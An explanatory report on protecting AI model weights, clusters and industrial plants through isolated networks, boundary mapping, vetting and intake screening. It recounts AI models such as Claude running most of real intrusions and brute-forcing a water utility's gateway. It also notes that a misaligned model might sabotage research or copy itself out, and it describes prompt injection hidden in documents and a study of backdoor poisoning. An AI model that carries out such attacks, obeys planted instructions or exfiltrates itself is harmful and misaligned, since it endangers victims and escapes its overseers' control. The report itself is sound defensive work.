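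Thieves value computing capacity they can reach. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, lost $600,000 worth of model access to an intruder who used one of its keys for three weeks, according to SANS. Running stolen jobs on an isolated cluster is much less convenient, because the thief has to get the work in and the results out. A state would more likely want to stop or slow the cluster.

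The last asset is AI that controls a plant's equipment or advises its operators. A state that altered this AI might cause a breakdown or hide the signs of one. RAND's scale does not cover such attacks, because both reports concern theft and exclude attacks that alter or stop a system. A water company with SL4 protection for its model weights may therefore have no protection for its pumps.

The ranking below, in which 1 is the most important asset, is a judgement for a typical owner of each kind.

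| Asset | Laboratory that trains its own model | Armed force using a bought model | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Research insights | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Training data | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Model outputs | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Computing capacity | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| AI that influences a plant | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The armed force ranks outputs first because they may include mission plans and intelligence assessments. It ranks the weights third because the supplier has other copies, but it would rank them higher if it had trained the model further on classified material. A utility's prediction models are small and fairly easy to replace, but the plant records they draw on would help a saboteur. The laboratory ranks plant AI last only as a target for theft or misuse for its own sake. Plant AI still needs protection if the cluster depends on the plant for cooling.

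### How AI tools change the attacker's costs

RAND defines attackers by their people, time and money, and AI tools change how much an attacker can do with each. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

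Much of the more recent evidence concerns Artex, the hacking tool that investigators also linked to the breach of the US intelligence agencies. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as software that gives an outside AI model a set of tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. Artex contains no AI model of its own. A person sets the goal and steps in at important decisions.

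The security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, an espionage group with apparent ties to China, had used one Artex controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and US defence and semiconductor companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that activity after a break-in was confirmed at nine of the targets.

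The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a much larger figure, about 140 compromised organisations, which CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop. That figure includes cases where CrowdStrike was only moderately confident that the intrusion had succeeded. Nine is the safer minimum, but the true number is probably higher.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could enter more than 1,500. That is nearly 40 times as many, although an AI agent may waste many commands on attempts that an experienced hacker would skip.

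The computing is probably cheap. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost $700, well within an OC2 attacker's budget. This estimate excludes the text the agents wrote. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* notes that the group behind the intrusion may have paid less by running models on its own computers.

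On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that various attackers had used Artex, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours. That figure probably comes from Microsoft, which reported it for several intrusions into cloud systems by Storm-0940, another group with ties to China. It would be wrong to assume that an isolated network would fall as quickly.

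The warning's figure of more than 2,250 customer environments in the ConnectWise Cloud Backup compromise refers to attempted sign-ins, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals*. Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly reports it as the number of environments the compromise gave access to. Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the attackers compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 7 per cent of the attempts, but still many victims for one campaign.

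Artex's developer withdrew the original code in October, but copies still circulate. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an Artex dashboard. Some may belong to legitimate security testers.

These tools help weak attackers too. CrowdStrike thinks one financially motivated person committed a series of thefts from South Korean financial companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes how the attacker used Artex to break in and asked Claude to help find buyers for the data. Earlier in 2026, another criminal with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* attributes that success to weak passwords and exposed management ports, and found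 no use of flaws in the firewalls.

Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there is no evidence yet of AI hacking without a person involved. Meyers thinks AI tools mainly speed up existing methods and let attackers use them on more targets at once.

Even so, a laboratory should reconsider who might attack it. If a state could run only 100 serious operations a year, a middling laboratory might reasonably have expected to be left alone. Vapor Panda's attacks were probably much shallower than a full OC4 operation, but a group that can attack 200 organisations in 11 days does not need to be so selective.

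A true air gap should make tools of this kind less effective. In a separate campaign that the security company Kaspersky investigated, the model ran on the attackers' server and sent commands to a simple program on the victim's network. Without a connection, the model could not receive the results or send the next command. A chain of servers like Velvet Ant's could restore that connection. The FBI also warned that Artex is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, which may be the systems that link an isolated network to the outside.

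An AI cluster has a further weakness because it already holds a capable model. An intruder who reached the cluster could in principle use the laboratory's own model to plan the rest of the attack without an outside connection.

### Whether attackers know enough to wreck a plant

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that getting into a plant's network is easier than knowing how to damage the plant. It draws on Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations, covering the second quarter of 2026.

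An intruder forced open valves in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but this intruder also knew which valves to open and what would happen to the compressors. Profero, the company that handled the response, attributes the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state.

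ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was built without that skill. An error in the code that checks for the right target makes it delete itself, and the part meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure is unfinished. But the part that spreads by USB drive works. The flaws are therefore little comfort to an isolated plant, since the attackers already had a way to get the malware inside.

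The sabotage program fast16, from about 2005, is at the other extreme. It corrupts the results of engineering simulations, including some calculations used in nuclear weapon design, and never touches machinery. The engineers see no sign of a fault. Whoever wrote it clearly understood the work they were sabotaging.

A case in Mexico suggests that AI could supply some of this knowledge. According to the security company Gambit, an unidentified attacker broke into nine government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Claude had written the attacker's main program, about 17,000 lines long, and improved it during the intrusion.

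The attacker was looking for data to steal until the network turned out to be linked to the utility's operational technology. Claude identified the network's industrial gateway as a valuable target. When the attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, Claude tried likely passwords across many accounts and failed, because the utility had chosen its passwords well. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

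Help Net Security sees this as the point where the knowledge gap starts to close. That is plausible, but Monterrey is weak evidence for it. Recognising an industrial gateway in a list of machines takes much less knowledge than deciding which pump to stop and when. The attack failed at the password, so it did not show whether Claude could have helped with the rest.

It helps to separate an attacker's knowledge of general engineering from their knowledge of a particular site. AI probably closes gaps in general engineering quite fast, because subjects such as how a compressor works are in textbooks and a language model can explain them to anyone. It can do little about a particular site until the attacker has stolen documents for it to read, such as the plant drawings and controller files that show which valve feeds which compressor.

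Attackers are already collecting such documents. According to CISA and its partners, a group they believe has ties to Iran has been connecting to exposed controllers in US water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The FBI found that the intruders had taken project files, which describe how a controller runs its equipment, and had changed the data on operators' screens. A utility therefore has good reason to rank plant records second, after the AI that influences the equipment.

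The rarity of sabotage is also poor evidence that states lack the knowledge to carry it out, since some may be holding back for fear of retaliation. An OC5 attacker can hire refrigeration engineers, and Stuxnet's makers evidently understood centrifuges. An assurance case for a plant should assume that a state attacker understands the plant's physical process, or give specific reasons why a particular attacker would not.

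### The fictional laboratory's choice

The laboratory's director has to decide which asset to protect, against which attacker, for how long, and how much loss to accept. All the figures for the laboratory are invented.

The main asset is the 1-terabyte file of weights. The director adds the cluster's availability, because an attacker could stop the cluster through its cooling plant. The claim doesn't cover research insights, since the researchers publish some of their methods and talk to colleagues elsewhere. The insights get ordinary precautions, such as training and limits on who can read design documents.

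The director chooses OC4 as the level of attacker to cover. A model that cost $80 million to train is valuable enough for a state group to target, and AI tools have reduced the effort an attack takes. OC4 also covers insiders, including the supplier's maintenance engineer. The director leaves out OC5 because the laboratory cannot afford the protection and doubts that its model is among any state's top few priorities. If that changes, a draft standard for SL5 is available.

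The period depends on how long the weights are worth stealing. If the computing needed to match a model keeps halving every eight months, the $80 million training cost falls to $10 million after 24 months. By then an OC4 group could train an equivalent for about the price of its operation, so the director sets the period at 24 months. This relies on a trend measured only up to 2023 and assumes that the group knows how to train such a model.

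Some secrets need protection for longer, including any confidential training data that the weights retain. Stolen passwords and keys can stay useful for years. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the operator gave the AI agent authentication keys from 2022, taken from a Greek government body's mail server, and they apparently still worked. The laboratory therefore has to replace its keys regularly and keep protecting old copies of the weights.

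The director accepts that an intruder might take up to 10 gigabytes of the weights, 1 per cent of the file, over the 24 months, because so small a part would be nearly useless as a model. That is an average of about 14 megabytes a day. This limit is adequate only if the intruder can do no more than copy the file. Someone able to run jobs on the cluster might train a much smaller model to imitate the large one and take that out instead, so the director also has to control who can run jobs. For availability, the director accepts that the cluster might be stopped for up to three days.

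The claim for the assurance case is then that, for 24 months, an OC4 attacker is unlikely to remove more than 10 gigabytes of the weights or to stop the cluster for more than three days. The director can accept those losses only while they fall mainly on the laboratory. If tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, other people would bear most of the harm from a theft, and the director would need to agree with the government on which attacker to cover and how much loss to accept.

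## Finding every path across the boundary

Once an owner has chosen an attacker to defend against and an asset to protect, the next step is to find every route from one to the other. The owner's list of boundary crossings is often incomplete. Someone adds a cable during a repair, or a supplier fits a modem, and nobody updates the diagram. In 2026, AI developers found that test environments they had thought were isolated were connected.

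Government agencies have written most of their advice on finding paths across the boundary for operational technology (OT), but the method also works for an AI cluster. A good starting point is *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in September 2025 with agencies from six other countries. The agencies advise owners to keep a "definitive record", an accurate and continually updated view of the whole system. For an isolated network, the most important part of that record is a map of the boundary.

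### Building the map

The owner starts by collecting documents, because reading them cannot crash a machine. These include network diagrams, equipment lists, supplier contracts and the settings of every firewall and switch. The owner uses them to list each declared connection, recording what it joins, what passes over it and in which direction, and who approved it. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026) also recommends a written business case for each connection and a senior person who answers for its risk. A connection that nobody can justify is a good candidate for removal.

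The owner then compares these records with the traffic. A passive monitoring tool reads a copy of the traffic and lists which machines communicate, without sending anything itself. If it finds a connection that isn't in the records, either someone approved it without recording it, or nobody approved it. The tool must run long enough to catch rare events, because a week of monitoring could easily miss a monthly transfer. Each sensor also covers only the part of the network where it is installed, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that automated tools may give only partial results in air-gapped or heavily divided networks.

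Active scanning finds machines that send less traffic by sending a message to every address and recording the replies. It is riskier because an old controller with little processing power may freeze or crash. The NCSC advises owners to use only scanning methods that each device's manufacturer has tested. The security team also needs to know the date and scope of the scan, or it may mistake an intruder's scan for the planned one.

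The next step is to interview operators, who often know about changes that were never added to the diagrams. The most useful questions are about what happens when something goes wrong, such as what operators do when the normal transfer fails, or how a fault log gets to the supplier at two in the morning. People will probably not admit to a forbidden shortcut if they expect punishment, so the owner should promise in advance to fix the shortcut and not to punish anyone who admits to using it.

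After the interviews, someone has to walk around the site, follow each cable to both ends and open the cabinets. NCSC points out that an unsecured radio link may be part of the network's boundary even if it isn't on the network diagram. A radio survey can find such links, but only while they are transmitting. The survey could miss a modem that switches on once a week, so the inspector also needs the manufacturer's parts list for each device.

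An inspector with an equipment list might also have caught the device that let a hacker into NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in April 2018. According to Hindustan Times, someone had connected a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, to the network without permission. The hacker went undetected for about ten months and took about 500 megabytes of data. The network was not air-gapped, but people can plug unapproved devices into an air-gapped one just as easily.

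Testing comes last because the testers need the map to know what to try. One team starts on the office network with an ordinary employee's account and tries to reach the isolated machines. Another starts on an isolated machine and tries to reach the outside. Owners tend to skip the second test, although many firewalls restrict incoming connections much more tightly than outgoing ones. If both teams fail, the owner has useful evidence that the network is isolated, but well short of proof, because the result shows only that those testers could not get through in the time they had.

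The sources will disagree. NCSC suggests checking each one for completeness, accuracy, age and consistency with the others, and investigating every conflict. Once the map is finished, anyone who changes a connection should also update the map. The map would save an attacker months of exploration, so the owner has to restrict who can read it.

### Who can cause an action where

A diagram of which machines exchange data can miss paths across the boundary. Suppose a management server on an isolated network accepts connections only from a backup server. The diagram shows no line from the office to the management server. But office administrators can edit the backup server's list of jobs, and those jobs run on the management server with full rights. An office administrator, or anyone who steals that administrator's password, can therefore run any program on the management server. Each step uses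 permitted access, much as in Operation Highland.

On a better map, an arrow from A to B means that someone who controls A can cause an action on B. The arrow's label gives the account used and what that account can do on B, such as read files, change settings or run programs. To find out what an attacker could reach, the owner marks the attacker's starting point, then keeps marking everything that an arrow leads to from a marked place until there is nothing new to mark. If the isolated network is marked by the end, the attacker has a path to it.

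NCSC recommends that all connections start from inside the protected network, so that the boundary does not have to accept any from outside. This is sensible, but it does not remove every path, because data can still come in over those connections. For example, when an isolated machine fetches updates from an office server, the machine starts the connection, but whoever controls the server still decides what the machine installs.

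The map also shows where an owner is relying on trust. Under zero trust, a system checks who is making each request and in what circumstances, even when the request comes from inside the network. Its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. CISA applies this to OT by asking owners to map how an intruder could move between systems, then put the strictest controls on the riskiest paths. It also tells owners not to buy equipment whose security depends on an air gap alone.

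CISA does not think OT owners can copy zero trust wholesale from office networks. Many old controllers cannot check logins, and locking out an operator during an emergency could injure someone. Plants therefore need emergency accounts that bypass the usual controls. These accounts belong on the map too, and NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the security team's most serious alarm.

The map also makes it easy to check NCSC's "browse-down" rule, which says that an administrator should manage a system only from a device that is at least as trustworthy as the system. An arrow that gives a less trusted machine administrative control over a more trusted one breaks this rule. For example, if an office laptop manages an isolated cluster, an attacker who takes over the laptop also gains control of the cluster.

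### The usual crossings

Some paths across the boundary are so common that an owner should check for each of them specifically. Updates are the hardest to do without, and anyone who can alter an update before it arrives can run a program on every machine that installs it.

Paths created by shared logins are harder to see. Many organisations keep all their accounts in one directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, and let the isolated network use it. CISA gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a group the US government has linked to China. If a plant and an office network share directory credentials, such intruders can steal them from the office network and use them to move into the plant. CISA recommends a completely separate directory for operational technology. Even then, an administrator who uses the same password in both places restores the link, and no network tool will show it.

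Backup software has to read almost everything on a network and write to the machines it restores, so its account is one of the most powerful on many networks. If the backups include model weights, the backup storage needs the same protection as the cluster.

Some monitoring programs that may look harmless can also restart services or run scripts, which lets whoever controls the monitoring screen control the machines. NCSC advises owners to make sure that monitoring, analytics and business systems cannot directly control equipment.

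Removable drives get into isolated networks partly because people want to help. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which University of Illinois researchers left 297 flash drives around their campus. People plugged in 48 per cent of them, most hoping to find the owner. The rate at a guarded laboratory would surely be lower, but staff there may be just as keen to return a lost drive. The usual precautions are to allow only approved drives, encrypt them and record each use. These do not include examining the files on a drive, which has to be done separately.

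A supplier's engineers may have plugged their maintenance laptop into a dozen other customers' networks that month. The isolated network's owner can keep a laptop on site for them to use instead, though their diagnostic software still has to cross the boundary.

Remote support lets a supplier fix a fault without travelling. It is most dangerous on a network with no internal divisions, where a contractor who connects to service one device can reach all the others. The NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which the supplier connects to an intermediate machine in a separate buffer network and that machine relays the session to the one device that needs work. It also recommends switching access on only when someone needs it. For a supplier who needs two two-hour sessions in a 30-day month, access would be open for 4 hours instead of 720. Someone still has to monitor each session, because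 an attacker who has already broken into the supplier can wait for the next one.

A supplier's contract may require round-the-clock access, which prevents the owner from switching that access off. NCSC advises owners to negotiate such terms away where they can, and otherwise to restrict the supplier to named devices and monitor what it does. Owners should also ask whether the supplier's equipment contains a 4G modem, because the supplier, or anyone who broke into the supplier, could use it to bypass the broker.

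### Insiders and escorts

Removing connections does not address the risk from people who already work inside. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for SL5, RAND's highest security level, sorts every job into one of five levels by how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems.

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the employer also interviews the applicant and their referees. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, so the levels differ more in the depth of the checks than in their frequency. Duties also increase with each level, from an ordinary confidentiality agreement at the bottom to restrictions at the top that continue after the person leaves.

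Thiergart and colleagues accept that this vetting may not be enough, and they leave open whether adequate vetting for SL5 requires the government's help. A private employer can use only the records the law lets it see, and a foreign agent with a clean past could pass every check.

Because vetting can fail, the draft also requires two authorized people to approve any critical operation on the protected models. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must hold the highest level. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. Suppose one administrator in 100 would help a foreign state (an invented figure) and each decides independently. Both members of a randomly chosen pair would then help in one case out of 10,000.

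A state can defeat a two-person approval rule by recruiting two friends, or one person who then persuades the other. An intruder may not need to recruit anyone if both people approve requests on the same compromised machine, where altered login software could record both passwords. Each approver should therefore have a separate device, preferably with a hardware key that software cannot copy.

Under the draft, only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Everyone else, including people at the second-highest level, must stay with an escort from the highest level, who logs what they do.

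An escort helps only if they understand the work they are watching. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers could not log in to the systems, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances, who typed in the commands. The escorts often had much less technical skill than the engineers, so they could not reliably tell a repair from an attack. Within days, Microsoft said that its China-based teams would no longer do this work.

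No public evidence shows that any of the engineers abused the arrangement. But a diagram of network connections would have shown only a cleared worker in the United States logging in to a military system. A map of actions would also have an arrow from an engineer in China, through the escort, to that system. To reduce the risk from that path, the owner could have a second engineer inside the organisation review each command before the escort enters it. Recording the session helps afterwards, but does not stop a harmful command from being entered.

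Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned or compromised AI model as an insider, because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their first draft has no controls specifically for this threat. An owner can at least put each AI agent on the map, with arrows for everything its account can do.

### Data diodes and content-checking gateways

Some crossings have to stay because the system needs them. For these, the owner can use hardware that limits what passes.

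With a data diode, unlike a firewall, an administrator cannot accidentally make the link two-way by entering the wrong setting.

NCSC explains that an attacker can still exploit a flaw in the receiving machine when data flows only one way. But the attacker will find it hard to control that machine from outside or get data back, at least until they find another way out. A diode that only lets data in therefore hinders espionage much more than sabotage.

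Some designers install two diodes in opposite directions so that programs on either side can exchange requests and replies. The NCSC calls this an anti-pattern when ordinary software on the trusted side handles the untrusted content. Even when both diodes work correctly, together they restore the two-way channel the owner was trying to avoid.

A content-checking gateway checks the content of data as well as its destination. Specialists call the wider approach "cross domain". NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating cross domain as a single box that removes the risk between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes it as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between areas with different levels of trust.

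In a typical inward pipeline, the gateway first ends the incoming connection, so nothing outside communicates directly with anything inside. It extracts the content, converts it to a simple format and checks that it has the structure the receiver requires. A process on the trusted side then opens a new connection and passes the content on.

A program that opens files to make them safe may have a flaw, and a file built to exploit that flaw could take over the program. For this reason, NCSC does not accept a diode followed by checking software as a cross-domain design. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content. The gateway also has to decrypt encrypted traffic before inspecting it, so an intruder who took over the gateway could read all of that traffic.

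| Control | What it prevents | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Connections that its rules forbid | Attacks over permitted connections, in either direction |
| Diode pointing out | Files and commands entering through the diode | Any data that a machine inside sends |
| Diode pointing in | Data leaving through the diode | Malicious files and false data |
| Content-checking gateway | Malformed files and commands outside the expected set | Well-formed content that is false, or that hides instructions or stolen data |

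The gateway's limits matter for AI because checking structure won't catch some inputs that can mislead a model. A temperature reading can have the right format but a false value, and a plant's model would act on it. An ordinary document can contain instructions aimed at a language model.

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, notes that threats can come from the more trusted side of a boundary as well as the less trusted side. Owners tend to assume that they come only from the less trusted side. The directorate also requires that nothing can bypass the checking components. The owner needs a complete map of the boundary to confirm this.

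Diodes also help during an incident. An owner who suspects an intrusion may want to cut every connection at once, but could then no longer monitor the equipment. NCSC suggests that if the monitoring data leaves through a diode, the owner may be able to keep that link running and cut the rest.

### The laboratory's nine crossings

In this invented example, the laboratory's director declared two crossings, the monthly updates and the monitoring feed to head office. A survey using the steps above finds nine.

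The management server sends commands to the cluster, so anyone who controls it can copy the weights. A backup server stores the cluster's settings but not its weights. The backup server and the cooling controller each have links on both sides of the boundary, so the laboratory counts each link separately. "Office" includes the head office.

| No. | Crossing | Arrow from | Arrow to | How the laboratory found it |
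|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly updates | Office | Management server | Declared |
| 2 | Monitoring feed | Office | Management server | Declared as outgoing only; a test showed that its firewall also lets connections in |
| 3 | Shared logins | Office | Backup server | Interviews |
| 4 | Backup job list | Office | Backup server | Server settings |
| 5 | Nightly backup login | Backup server | Management server | Traffic monitoring |
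| 6 | 4G modem | Supplier | Cooling controller | Cabinet inspection |
| 7 | Maintenance laptop | Supplier | Management server | Interviews |
| 8 | Wireless temperature sensors | Anyone nearby | Cooling controller | Radio survey |
| 9 | Login that the cooling AI uses to read workloads | Cooling controller | Management server | Cable tracing |

The director wants to remove as few crossings as possible while breaking every path from outside to the management server. Crossings 1, 2 and 7 each lead straight to the server, so all three must be removed. Paths through 3 and 4 must also pass through 5, so removing 5 breaks them. Removing 9 likewise stops anyone who comes in through 6 or 8. The director therefore has to remove five crossings: 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9.

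Breaking every path requires removing at least five crossings, because the map contains five paths, no two of which share a crossing: 1 alone, 2 alone, 7 alone, 3 followed by 5, and 6 followed by 9. Each removal can break only one of these.

This protects the weights but not the cluster's availability. Someone who gets in through the modem could still stop the cluster by switching off its cooling. To protect both, the director must also remove 6 and 8. Nobody outside could then reach the cooling controller, so 9 can stay. That makes six removals in total: 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

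The laboratory can remove most of these paths without losing the functions they served. An outward diode replaces the firewall on the monitoring feed. The management server sends its settings to the backup server through a second diode, so the backup server no longer needs to log in. The laboratory takes out the modem, wires the sensors and buys a laptop that never leaves the site. The supplier's engineer works on that laptop beside an escort who knows the cluster.

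The six removals do not restrain the laboratory's own administrators, who already control the management server and can reach it without crossing the boundary. The director therefore requires two of them to approve any copying of the weights.

Crossing 1 is the only one the director cannot remove, because the cluster needs its updates. The diagnostic software for the new laptop has to come in the same way. An attacker who can tamper with a file before the laboratory carries it in therefore still has a path to the weights.

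## Checking what is brought in

The fictional laboratory's staff hold the monthly delivery in a separate system, called a staging area, until they have checked everything in it. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require the staging area to be physically separate from internal systems and forbid the transfer of any outside data that has not passed screening.

Every item should go through the same steps. When a delivery arrives, staff note what it contains, who brought it and whether anyone ordered it. They establish where it came from and check its digital signature, if it has one. They examine it with automated tools, and a person reviews anything the tools flag. A second person approves its admission. Staff record the checks, the approver's name and the item's hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file's contents and changes if anyone alters the file.

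Good records let the laboratory correct a mistake later. If a supplier announces in June that intruders had been in its systems since March, staff can list everything they accepted from that supplier in those months and find the machines that received it. Thiergart and colleagues also want owners to record which version of a detector screened each batch of data, so they can rescreen old batches when a better version comes out.

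The staging machine opens files that may be malicious, and an intruder who took it over could make it report those files as clean. It should therefore have no network connection to the cluster, and staff should rebuild it from a trusted copy after each delivery.

### Hardware

Nobody can read a chip the way they can read code, so many hardware checks concern who made a device and who has handled it since. The SL5 draft calls for an inventory of suppliers that lists what each one provides and how critical it is. It also requires contracts to extend the security requirements to subcontractors. On delivery, staff can compare serial numbers with a list that the manufacturer sent separately. This helps detect a device swapped in transit, but not a part added to the original device.

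An inspection may find the added part. The draft suggests X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. These methods are much less likely to reveal a small change inside a chip with billions of transistors. Thiergart and colleagues accept that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass all its other security mechanisms.

Devices also arrive with firmware, the built-in software that starts them up. Under the draft, AI accelerators (the specialised chips that do a model's calculations) must reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an intruder controls the host computer. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of the chips by trying to load unsigned firmware, trying to read protected memory from the host computer, and checking that each chip can produce a valid attestation report.

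Testing a sample is a good way to find faults that affect a whole batch, but it can easily miss tampering with a few units. Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 accelerators and the buyer tests 50. If all of them accept unsigned firmware, the first test will show it. If someone has tampered with only five, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 23 per cent.

Buying equipment from two suppliers can reduce the risk if the two makes are used in series. The draft requires this only for the encryptors that protect network links between an organisation's sites. Each encryptor encrypts all the traffic, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. If each make has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw (an invented figure) and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 per cent. If the owner used one make on half the links and the other make on the rest, the chance that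 at least some traffic was exposed would be 19 per cent.

The flaws may not be independent, because two manufacturers can use the same chip or the same encryption software. The arrangement also doesn't work for accelerators, since a second chip cannot protect data that the first one has to read to do its calculations.

### Software and what a signature proves

To sign an update, a supplier computes the file's hash and uses a secret key to produce a signature that matches only that hash. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature. If it is valid, someone with access to the secret key signed the file and nobody has changed it since. The laboratory should obtain the public key by a separate route, because an attacker who replaces a file on a download site may also be able to replace a key posted there.

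A valid signature doesn't show that software is safe. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had broken into the systems SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, used to build its product. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the update, so the signature was genuine, and the company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. Staff who checked the signature and carried the update into an isolated network by hand would have brought in the intruders' code too. That code would probably have done little there, because it relied on an internet connection for its instructions. But an attacker targeting an isolated network could include the instructions in advance, as Stuxnet's makers did.

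Old versions, including those with known flaws, still have valid signatures, so staff have to check that an update is the current one.

Examining an update can catch some of what a signature check misses. The usual method is to install it on a test machine set up like the cluster and watch which files it changes and what it tries to contact. The SolarWinds code stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a shorter test could have missed it.

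TrendAI's *Securing Sovereign AI*, a guide from a security vendor, recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone recreate a program from its source code and compare the result with the supplier's file. The comparison would reveal code inserted during the build, as at SolarWinds, but not harmful code already in the source. Many commercial suppliers also don't let customers see their source code.

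The laboratory could also hold each update for a few weeks in case other customers find a problem. But its security fixes already wait an average of 15 days, and this would lengthen the delay. A reasonable compromise is to hold back new features but admit urgent security fixes after the ordinary checks.

AI software takes more checking because it usually consists of many packages by different authors. TrendAI recommends a bill of materials, a list of every component and where it came from. When someone finds a malicious package, staff can check the list to see whether they have it, though the list doesn't make any component safer.

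After admitting an item, the laboratory should sign it with its own key and set the machines inside to reject anything without that signature. A file that bypasses the staging area will then not run. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require that systems with direct access to the protected models run only code that the organisation has tested and signed. TrendAI advises keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a device from which even an administrator cannot extract it. An administrator may still be able to use the device to sign a bad file, so the laboratory should require two people to approve each signature.

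### Model files

Some model files can run code. Many older ones use pickle, a format the Python programming language uses to store objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it. A researcher who only wants to try out a model may therefore start an attacker's program. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. Staff can refuse pickle files, or convert them to a newer format on a staging machine and then wipe the machine. Some models also come with program files, which need the same checks as other software.

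Converting the file does not undo changes an attacker has made to the weights. A file with altered weights still loads normally and contains only numbers, so an examiner has no suspicious code to find. Staff can compare the file's hash with one that the developer has signed. A match rules out changes made after signing, but an intruder may have altered the weights before then, or the developer may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

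Organisations often start from a model in a public repository and train it further. TrendAI warns that a poisoned base model would pass its hidden behaviour on to every organisation that builds on it. The checks on base models should also cover adapters, which are small files that modify a model's behaviour, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour is a further but imperfect safeguard.

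### Documents that carry instructions

Prompt injection also works on an isolated model. A manual, research paper or fault report from outside could contain instructions to, for example, approve an unsafe cooling setting.

The standard way to clean a document is to convert it to plain text and remove macros and embedded files. TrendAI points out that this offers no protection here, because the text itself is the attack. Staff need a tool that looks for instructions addressed to a model. If that tool is a language model, the document may mislead it too, and the SL5 draft mentions inputs designed to compromise AI systems that review code. A screening model should therefore be able to flag documents but not admit them. The model that later reads the document inside the network should have as few permissions as its job allows, in case the screening failed.

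### The 250-document study

Poisoned training data affects what a model learns, so its effects can last long after anyone has looked at the documents. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning a larger model takes more documents. It had seemed to take far more, because researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a percentage of the training data, and larger models train on more data. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also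 varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with part of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

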